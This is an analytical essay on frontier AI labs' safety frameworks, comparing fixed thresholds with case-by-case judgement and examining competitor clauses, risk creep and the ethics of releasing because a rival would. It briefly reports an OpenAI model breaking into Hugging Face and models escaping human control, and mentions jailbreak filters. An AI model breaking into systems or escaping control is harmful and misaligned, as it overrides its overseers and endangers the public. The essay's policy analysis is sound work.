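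The example also supports rules in one respect, because it shows that a rule can be worth following even if it is wrong about most of the models it stops. Without a test, a lab would gain from pausing every model only if H were more than 10 times D. With the test, pausing only the flagged models is better than pausing every model or none whenever H is between 3.25 and 37 times D. A ratio above 3.25 is easy to imagine for a catastrophe that kills many people, although H includes only the harm that this lab's delay would prevent.

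Better evidence reduces false alarms. Suppose the lab gives every flagged model a second test with the same accuracy, and pauses only those that fail both. A model that fails twice is dangerous 64% of the time, so a pause is worthwhile if H exceeds about 1.6 times D. But the lab now releases 3.6 dangerous models for every hundred it tests, up from 2. If the second test costs nothing, requiring it is better only when H is below 10 times D. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both consist of written questions about biology.

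### Pressure on the people who judge

These calculations treat the test's accuracy as fixed, but a company has reasons to choose a lenient test or read the results generously if crossing a threshold would hurt it. Karnofsky writes that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, since it would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

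This insider's testimony about pressure doesn't prove that any result was wrong. It is more believable because it reflects badly on his employer, but it also supports the change he wanted.

An escape clause for competition wouldn't have solved the problem. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a lab relying on one would have a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company won't follow.

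Karnofsky expected honest risk reports to become easier once a finding of danger no longer had such severe consequences. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research fits this prediction. But Anthropic had already dropped the requirement to pause by August, when it still judged the acceleration to be below the threshold in its Risk Report. Dropping the requirement may have made the later admission easier, but it also made the admission less protective, because it no longer triggered a pause.

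Deciding case by case doesn't remove the pressure to underestimate risk either. A lab that weighs risks and benefits at each launch still gains from a low risk estimate, because a high one weakens the argument for release. Under a fixed rule, the pressure falls mostly on the finding of whether the model exceeds the rule's threshold, while under full discretion it can affect every estimate, including the probability of misuse and the value of the product. If a rule's requirements increased in smaller steps, such as extra monitoring before a delay and a short delay before a long one, less would depend on any single finding.

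### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky thinks that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. The last condition means that the goal should still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. He compares an impossible goal to running five kilometres while trying to break the world record, when most people would run faster by aiming for their own best time. The goals of Anthropic's old policy do unevenly on his test:

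| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop users from tricking models into helping with weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | He is unsure it deserved so much effort |
| Protect model weights at ASL-3, leaving out sophisticated insiders | Not very | Yes | Doubtful, because other security work may matter more |
| Protect weights at ASL-3, including from sophisticated insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Doubtful for the same reason |
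| Protect weights from state-backed attackers | Yes | Not without a pause or something close to one | Not if Anthropic had to slow down alone |

Anthropic's work on the first of these goals is the best evidence for binding rules. The company built filters that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the aim as preventing universal jailbreaks, which are methods that bypass the safeguards consistently enough to extract long chains of dangerous instructions. Karnofsky believes the company would never have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

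In his account, much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to put the filters into products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside companies that offered the models had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and different views of the danger. The policy made it clear to everyone that the leadership supported the goal. Some other companies have built similar filters, so a promise as strict as Anthropic's may not have been necessary, though several of those companies had frameworks too.

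The success was also less complete than it first appeared, because the rule had produced strong filters without ensuring that they ran everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its Risk Report of August 2026, one of the reports that replaced the rule.

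The record on security is mixed. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so with these limits a thief would need a long time to copy them, and the company might notice. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

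He says the urgency disappeared at the higher levels. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

A defender of the old rule can answer that if no company can meet the standard of keeping a certain model from a hostile state, perhaps no company should build that model yet. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic could reach the standard if it paused, potentially for years, so by "achievable" he partly means achievable without falling behind. His objection to these targets therefore depends on his view that one lab stopping alone would do little good.

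### Would a lone pause raise the alarm?

Besides gaining time, a pause might persuade governments and rivals that the danger is real, but Karnofsky doubted this in February 2026. He expected a lab that paused as a warning to look deluded, because it could no longer show that its models were safe but couldn't yet convince others that they were dangerous. He also argued that the leading lab is the most credible one to propose that all of them stop, so a lab that gives up its lead may lose influence over whether the others do.

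Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have spurred action. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they see the loss from the policy change as limited.

The disagreement is partly about whether a pause needs to show that a lab's warnings are sincere or that they are correct. Because pausing is expensive, it is good evidence that the lab's managers believe their own warnings, but much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct. An official who suspects the lab of exaggerating to get attention should take a pause seriously, but one who thinks the managers are sincere and mistaken has little reason to change their mind. The view that they are mistaken is hard to refute while the technical evidence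 is ambiguous.

If a lab delayed a product under a published rule, outsiders could see that it hadn't invented a safety reason to excuse the delay, because it had announced the trigger beforehand. But they might also conclude that the lab was only obeying an old document, and learn less about what its managers now believe.

Later events suggest that a pause gets a better reception when people can see the danger. OpenAI paused in August 2026 after its model broke into Hugging Face, and the next month the heads of four leading labs endorsed slower progress. Nobody can separate the pause's effect from the break-in's, but OpenAI's rivals didn't treat it as a crank. Karnofsky had thought that a lone pause might one day be the best option, but he had very low confidence that anyone could specify the right circumstances in advance. That is a reason not to promise a pause, but a lab could accept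 it and still decide to pause.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about how precise laws should be. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when somebody decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers fix its content in advance, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards usually take more work to use, since drivers have to predict what a court would say and courts have to work it out.

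A rule is therefore more worthwhile when it will govern many similar cases. A frontier lab makes only a few major releases a year, each different from the last, which favours standards. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. This favours rules for teams that build safeguards, because they have to start work long before launch and need to know what requirements the filter will have to meet.

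Kaplow distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed the rule is, and the two are easy to confuse. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has replaced simple definitions of its thresholds with more specific ones. Its definition for automated research now includes numbers for cost and speed, but somebody still has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Adding detail to a rule doesn't settle a case in advance if nobody can measure what the detail refers to.

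*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as they learn what works. Anthropic went in roughly the opposite direction. It started with fixed tests and a sixfold margin, then asked for an argued case, and now asks for a "strong argument". Karnofsky's experience supports the order the paper recommends. But the paper also recommends that regulators watch closely how developers apply the principles, whereas a lab that sets its own standard also decides whether it has met it.

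### What a lab can still fix in advance

The main reply to Karnofsky is that the people who decide case by case usually have a stake in the release. In the noisy-test example, suppose H is 10 times D and a committee reviews each flagged model and may clear it. If the committee correctly clears 60% of the false alarms, it avoids 10.8 needless delays per hundred models. Each dangerous model it wrongly clears avoids one delay but does as much harm as ten. The committee does better than an automatic pause only if it wrongly clears fewer than 15% of the dangerous models that the test caught. If it clears 30% of them, the net harm from its mistakes is twice the benefit of its correct clearances.

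A committee of independent experts with good evidence might do better than a fixed rule, but Anthropic has sometimes had much weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests by early 2026. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Those employees probably knew the model better than any outsider, but they worked for the company that would bear the consequences of their answer. Anthropic's policy still had a fixed threshold at the time, so a rule doesn't remove discretion when only insiders can judge whether its condition has been met.

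Outsiders also find it hard to check compliance with a vague standard. Anthropic's first policy set a deadline for testing, so the company could report that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Nobody can show in the same way that an argument falls short of "strong". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, adds that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

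Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write a good report. He relies instead on readers comparing labs. If one lab publishes a thorough report, readers can see that another lab's is thin and may press it to improve. This could work for companies that care about their reputation for safety and employ people who take the reports seriously. It helps less with a report that is thorough but wrong because, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

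A lab that can't set a reliable threshold can still decide in advance who approves a release, what it must publish, and how long a policy change must wait before taking effect. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval above a certain capability level, and minimum staffing or funding for the roadmap's goals. These commitments place a relatively small burden on the lab and remain sensible if a forecast about biology turns out to be wrong. Outsiders can also check them more easily than a claim about risk, if the lab publishes the records.

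Labs can also commit to procedures too early. Karnofsky defends Anthropic's decision to require outside review only for extremely capable models, on the grounds that few organisations could do it impartially. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety, and some may become major donors to the non-profits that would review the company. If a lab commits to a review before a suitable reviewer exists, it could have to accept a bad review or break its commitment.

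A waiting period has less of this problem. Karnofsky wants some friction when a lab revises its policy, but less than he encountered. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it appeared. A fixed three-month notice period would hardly have slowed that revision, but it would stop a lab from loosening a threshold in the week before a launch.

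## What happens when safeguards depend on rivals' safeguards?

A lab can also build flexibility into its framework with a competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards without amending the framework once a rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework referred to rivals' models in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

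### How the exception widened

In 2023, METR suggested an escape clause that a lab could use only if it believed that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate danger of catastrophe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer.

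Anthropic's first policy, published the same month, had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would use the exception only in consultation with government authorities.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much wider clause. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

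OpenAI had no such clause until April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
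- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows that, but a rival's release isn't enough by itself.

OpenAI's conditions are more specific than METR's, but the declaration they require is nearly the opposite and much easier for a company to make. To use OpenAI's clause, a lab has to declare that it isn't making the world meaningfully more dangerous, whereas METR's clause requires it to declare that its own scaling is no longer safe.

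Google DeepMind's first framework didn't mention competitors. The second, in February 2025, said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google removed that line in September but kept similar, narrower provisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, lets reviewers consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Reviewers may also accept a level of security because it matches what other developers apply to comparable models. This security provision is less demanding than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to do better than the rival.

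The other three companies include the comparison in their definitions of danger. In the 2025 texts that Williams and colleagues examined, Meta counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies released models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would be critical. A rival's launch could therefore free Meta from its duty to stop development. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

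Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Existing tools might include rivals' models, but Amazon doesn't say so.

| Clause | What sets it off | What the lab owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably dangerous and nothing else has worked | An admission that its own scaling is unsafe, and continued work on limits for everyone |
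| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | An acknowledgement of the overall risk, and a campaign for US regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Public notice, and safeguards better than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Similar public models have weak mitigations | No separate duty |

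### Has any lab used one?

No lab appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic's 2024 clause lapsed when the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its new commitments depend on rivals in other ways.

When Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to invoke the competitor clause in its Preparedness Framework, but it justified the September 2026 release by the strength of its own safeguards and didn't appeal to anyone else's model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to its next Critical models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework but didn't mention the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, contains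 no competitor clause, but the company continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

Rivals' models may have influenced OpenAI's decisions even without an announcement. Under another passage of the OpenAI framework, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions don't apply there, so the group could give a rival's weak safeguards some weight without using the clause, and the company would have no specific duty to announce it.

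Google's decisions are even harder to check because its provisions are part of an ordinary risk assessment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, points out that the framework doesn't identify who can block a deployment or say what happens when internal teams disagree. To find out whether a rival's model had changed a decision, an outsider would have to look in the safety report. The report for Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026, is 217 pages long, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

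### Why a careful lab might want one

In the earlier example, ten groups seek help with a weapon, and nine of them could use a rival's model instead. If Alder's filter costs $20 million a year in computing power and lost customers, it stops all ten groups for $2 million each while Alder has the only capable model. Once Birch releases an equally capable model with no filter, Alder pays the same $20 million to stop one group. Alder might then protect more people by spending the money elsewhere, such as on vaccines or on helping Birch build a filter.

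A fixed threshold does not account for this change, so it can penalise the developer that takes the threshold most seriously. Alder must still bear the full burden of safeguards that have lost most of their effect, while Birch bears none and gains customers whose harmless questions Alder's filter keeps blocking.

The argument is especially convincing for the security of model weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief has little reason to steal Alder's, and expensive protection against theft achieves little. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when setting security measures. It is less clear whether the code allows this for other safeguards.

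OpenAI is also concerned that cautious companies could lose out commercially. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a proposal that the company made on 30 November 2026, partly to prevent this. The proposal would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. If all the labs followed such a rule, they would have much less need for competitor clauses.

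The benefits of weaker safeguards may also be smaller than they look. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a lab that meets high standards early has less to change when regulations take effect. Lowering safeguards could increase a lab's legal liability, because a lab that once guarded against a danger would struggle to argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

A court also might not accept the argument that a rival would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

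### Three things a lab has to know

The case for a competitor clause assumes that the lab has judged the situation correctly. Williams and colleagues break that judgement into three steps.

First, the lab has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Labs struggle to determine this even for their own models, which they can test as much as they like. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Labs have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help. If a lab overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

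Next, it has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of their protections secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing a public model may not reveal measures the developer took before launch. Two labs may also use different techniques and get equally good results. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

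Finally, the lab has to show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. It must decide what counts as a meaningful increase, which safeguards it can relax and by how much. The frameworks don't explain how the companies carry out any of the three steps.

Small doubts about each judgement add up. If a lab is 80% sure of each of three judgements, and its mistakes are independent, it should be only 51% sure that all three are right. Having more competitors raises the chance of wrongly triggering a clause, because one apparently careless rival is enough. With five well-protected rivals, and a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one to be unguarded, a lab has a 41% chance of making that mistake at least once.

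Williams and colleagues also warn that a company may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals', and that competitive pressure could reinforce both mistakes. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is only as reliable as the company's comparison of their safeguards.

### When total risk rises anyway

A lab that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's can increase total risk, even if it judges the rival perfectly. For deliberate misuse, the argument for lowering safeguards holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models.

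Suppose 100 would-be attackers start with Alder's model because it is better known, and Alder's filter stops them all. If 80% of them know that Birch's model would help, and 90% of those manage to switch, 72 get help from Birch. If Alder then removes its filter, the other 28 get help too, a 39% increase, although Alder has only matched what was already on the market. Switching could be especially hard if users have to download Birch's model and run it on their own computers.

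Models can also be more dangerous in combination. If one is better at planning an attack and another at writing the code, an attacker with unguarded access to both could do more than with either alone. Even if two labs each correctly judge that the other's model is about as dangerous as their own, they may create a new danger by both relaxing their safeguards.

The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a model without safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million, and good safeguards prevent nearly all such cases. If Birch has 10 million users and no safeguards, about 10 people get such advice. If Alder, with 30 million users, drops its safeguards too, the total rises to about 40. Birch's lack of safeguards had not put Alder's users at risk, because they weren't looking for the least careful model.

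The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If each unguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2% with two models and about 10% with ten, assuming the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues think escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

Google DeepMind partly follows this distinction. It lists rivals' mitigations among the factors to consider for misuse, but omits them from the corresponding list for misaligned models and models that speed up AI research. In both cases, however, it accepts security for model weights that matches other developers' security.

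### Slow erosion and sudden erosion

A series of individually reasonable decisions can also wear safeguards down. Suppose every lab may release a model that adds up to 10% to the risk of the riskiest model already available. The first lab uses the full allowance, and its model becomes the standard of comparison for the next lab. After n releases, the riskiest model is 1.1ⁿ times as dangerous as the original one. Smaller allowances have the same effect more slowly:

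| Increase allowed per release | After 4 releases | After 8 releases | After 12 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 times | 1.17 times | 1.27 times |
| 5% | 1.22 times | 1.48 times | 1.80 times |
| 10% | 1.46 times | 2.14 times | 3.14 times |

Six labs that each launched two models a year would reach the last column in a year. No single release would look alarming, so Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog in slowly heating water. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from the way companies use marginal risk.

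Risk can multiply in exactly the same way even if no lab intends to add any. This happens if each lab tries to match the riskiest available model but overestimates that model's danger by 10%. Measuring every release against the original model would prevent this, because the twelfth release could then be at most 1.1 times as risky as the original.

OpenAI's clause offers some protection against this process. It requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, so a model released under the clause shouldn't become the riskiest one available if the two companies' models are equally capable. For misuse, Google's reviewers ask whether the *increase* in the likelihood of harm is acceptable. That is the right question for a single launch, but reviewers could approve many small increases unless somebody also tracks the total.

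Labs' safeguards can also collapse quickly after one lab weakens its own. Suppose five labs each receive 100 requests that could end in serious harm, and each lab's safeguards miss 5, for a total of 25. One lab then weakens its safeguards to save money and misses 50. What happens next depends on whether the people making the requests look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

| | Users stay with their usual lab | Users all go to the weakest lab |
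|---|---|---|
| Before the defection | 25 | 25 |
| One lab defects, the others hold firm | 70 | 250 |
| The other four match the defector | 250 | 250 |

If users stay with their current lab, the defection adds 45 missed requests and the other labs' response adds 180, four times as many. If users all move to the weakest lab, the defection causes all the damage, and strict safeguards at other labs no longer prevent any of it. Competitor clauses are based on an assumption close to the second case. That may be roughly right for determined attackers, but it is wrong for people who ask their usual chatbot for medical advice.

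Requiring labs to do slightly better than the defector would hardly help in the first case. If the other four labs each missed 45 requests instead of 50, the total missed would still be 230. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent such a large reduction in safeguards, if the company applies it honestly. If two labs both adopted its requirement to stay more protective, they couldn't both use the other's weak safeguards as an excuse, since each would have to be stricter than the other. With a requirement only to match each other, they could both stay at the lower level indefinitely.

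### At least as safe as what already exists

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway signalling system more dangerous than the best in use would fail, even if an older system somewhere was worse. Under a competitor clause, a lab could point to the worse system as a reason to lower its own standards.

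Whether standards rise or fall depends on what each new system is compared with. If every new system has to be at least as safe as the safest existing one, safety can stay level or improve. If each of twelve successive systems were 5% less risky than the one before, the last would carry about 54% of the original risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They found somewhat similar reasoning in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if many already hold the virus. However, those laboratories are under strict outside oversight.

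Google's security provision sounds a little like the transport principle, because it involves checking whether protections "match or exceed" those on similar models. But Google doesn't specify which similar models. The provision would keep standards up if the comparison is with the best-protected model, but could pull them down if it's with the worst-protected.

Frontier AI would be difficult to regulate in the same way as railways, which have long accident records and new lines that resemble old ones. A new AI model may have an ability that no earlier model had. If greater ability is itself a source of danger, strictly requiring every model to be as safe as its predecessors could block nearly all progress, including models with large benefits.

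A fixed historical baseline is less restrictive and still stops the gradual drift. Under its governance framework, OpenAI judges one level of biological and chemical risk by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's launch can't change the comparison. But a careful lab may have to keep guarding against help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

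## Is it right to release because a rival would anyway?

Even if a lab correctly predicts that a rival would release anyway, and its own release would add nothing to the total risk, many people would hesitate to call the release right. Philosophers have debated this kind of hesitation since the 1970s, mostly in discussions of weapons.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this dilemma in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and no job. His wife works to support the family, which is a strain because they have small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The older man points out that the laboratory won't close if George turns down the post. It will go to another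 chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

If only outcomes matter, George should obviously take the job, since his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was right, and he was more confident that it wasn't obvious. He thought people are especially responsible for what they do themselves, more than for what they fail to stop others from doing. He argued that George would lose his integrity if he had to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

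A lab with a careless rival is in a position like George's, except that George keeps the keener man out by taking the post. Only one chemist can have it. A lab that launches leaves its rival's model on the market and replaces it only for customers who switch. Suppose Birch's model seriously harms 10 users in every million, and Alder's, with better but unfinished safeguards, would harm 4. Birch has 10 million users, so it harms 100 people. If Alder launches and takes 4 million of those users, Birch harms 40 fewer. But if 6 million newcomers also join Alder, its model harms 40 of its 10 million users, which cancels the reduction, and any more newcomers would raise the total above 100.

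### The replacement argument

Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). He noticed that it would cover almost anything, because somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or a camp guard. Yet people who judge acts by their consequences have trouble explaining what is wrong with it. For a lab, the argument runs as follows:

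1. If this lab holds its model back, a rival will release a comparable one.
2. The rival will do so regardless of what this lab does.
3. Releasing the model therefore leaves nobody worse off than holding it back.
4. A release that leaves nobody worse off isn't wrong.

Labs can rarely be certain about what a rival will release. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would release a similar model anyway, a lab that goes ahead still causes, on average, a tenth of the harm. If the rival would have launched three months later, the lab causes three months' worth. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, raises similar doubts about governments that defend arms sales this way, since they would have to know how much other suppliers would sell, when, and at what price. He thinks officials should presume that a sale makes a difference, because customers usually have a reason for choosing one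 supplier over another. The same presumption applies to a lab whose customers are eager for its model even though they could already use a competitor's.

The rival may also be releasing because it expects this lab to release. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar point about companies that might create digital copies of human minds and justify mistreating them by saying that competitors would do the same. If every company accepted that excuse, together they would create the competition that each of them cites, and the excuse would lose its basis if they all rejected it. In an assurance game, two labs that distrust each other can each correctly predict that the other will release, but only because both act on their predictions.

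Labs that trust their own safety work more than their rivals' have another reason to hurry, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls benevolent preemption. A lab that expects its rivals to cause a catastrophe sees a moral benefit in deploying first, so it speeds up its release. If four labs each believe they are the safest, all four speed up, even though at least three are wrong.

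Predictions about rivals can also become outdated quickly. thezvi quotes the researcher known as davidad, who argued in early 2026 that a multilateral agreement to slow down was no longer plausible and that racing was now the right move. That September the leading labs endorsed slower progress, which counts against his view, though they haven't agreed on a pace. The claim that a rival will act regardless is much safer when the rival has already acted, for instance by publishing a model's weights.

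### Does it really make no difference?

Even if the rival would release regardless, this lab's decision may have other effects. Glover lists several that follow when a scientist refuses weapons work. The scientist can look for more useful work, may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that such effects aren't always enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job, because few people would notice his refusal, whereas they would have noticed Bertrand Russell's. A frontier lab is closer to Russell's position, since there are only a handful of such labs and governments, rivals and recruits watch what each one does.

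Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover calls them spirals and gives the example of a currency. When some people stop buying it, confidence falls, so more people stop. It is usually hard to predict where a spiral will begin. One more lab dropping a safeguard may change nothing, or it may convince the remaining labs that the safeguard won't last.

Glover has a separate reply for harms too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they come back, and this time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, not none. This principle fits harms that build up gradually, such as bad medical advice from many chatbots. It fits a weapon recipe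 less well, because a second copy of a recipe that everyone already has may add no harm.

Someone could accept that a release makes no difference and still think it wrong. Christensen discusses a case from Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to shoot a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but accepting seems wrong. A lab's plans, unlike the traveller's, don't require anyone to be hurt. But Christensen suggests that a seller of this kind can still be faulted for treating other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for gain, unlike a funeral director, who profits from misfortune by relieving it.

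Glover was less impressed by the wish to keep one's hands clean. He associates it with Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks that other people often suffer for this kind of purity, and that we can admire someone's character while disagreeing with their decision. If Alder's launch really would draw users away from a worse product, holding back to keep its hands clean would leave those users with the worse product.

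Christensen also distinguishes between exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference and those who would sell even if it did. A lab can ask whether it would hold back if its rival did. If it wouldn't, the rival's conduct isn't its reason for releasing.

### Judging the act or the rule

Act consequentialists judge each act by its results, so they support the replacement argument whenever a release truly makes no difference. Rule consequentialists judge an act by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Hooker (2020) defends rule consequentialism in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, but points out that hardly any consequentialist wants people to calculate the results of every act. People often lack the information, and getting it can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also tend to underestimate harm to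 others when they stand to gain. Because everyone knows this, nobody would trust a person who kept promises only when the calculation favoured it. These problems are at least as serious when a lab decides on a release as they are in everyday life.

Hooker compares two ways of making a thousand decisions. The first leads to the best act 990 times and to a disaster 10 times. The second leads to a slightly worse act than the best every time. If each slightly worse act loses 1 unit of value, the second way is better whenever each disaster loses more than 100.

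The two theories disagree when someone follows a good rule and the results are worse than if they had broken it. Suppose Alder waits because of its rule, and the delay helps nobody. An act consequentialist can say that the rule was worth adopting but that waiting was wrong. Hooker finds it strange to condemn people for using the procedure a theory tells them to use. On his view, Alder acted rightly if the best rules required it to wait.

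Smart called this kind of obedience "rule worship." Hooker replies that the charge assumes an overriding duty to produce the best results, which he doesn't accept. He defends rule consequentialism because he thinks it matches people's considered moral beliefs better than other theories do and justifies those beliefs impartially. His reply is less useful to a lab that defends its framework purely as a way to reduce risk, because that lab did adopt the rule for its results.

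### Is a competitor clause one exception too many?

David Lyons raised a different problem in 1965. If the best rules are those with the best results, every rule seems to need an exception for each case where breaking it would do more good. "Don't lie" becomes "don't lie except in cases like this", and eventually the rules require exactly what case-by-case calculation would. Glover applies this to weapons research. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But if the scientist turns the job down, someone equally qualified will take it. If everyone in that situation took the job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused.

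The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives the usual reply that the theory ranks rules by the results of people *accepting* them. Long lists of exceptions are hard to teach, and people can't rely on anyone to keep a promise if they know that others are always ready to add another exception.

A competitor clause isn't necessarily an exception of this damaging kind, since people can easily learn a single published exception with clear conditions. But the clause's wording matters. If labs may drop a safeguard only after a rival has dropped it, and every lab complies, nobody goes first and the exception never applies. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. With that wording, two labs could each lower their safeguards because they expected the other to, and both would be following the rule. OpenAI's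 condition about overall risk requires its managers to do much of the calculation that a simple rule would have spared them.

### What the best rules ask when others break them

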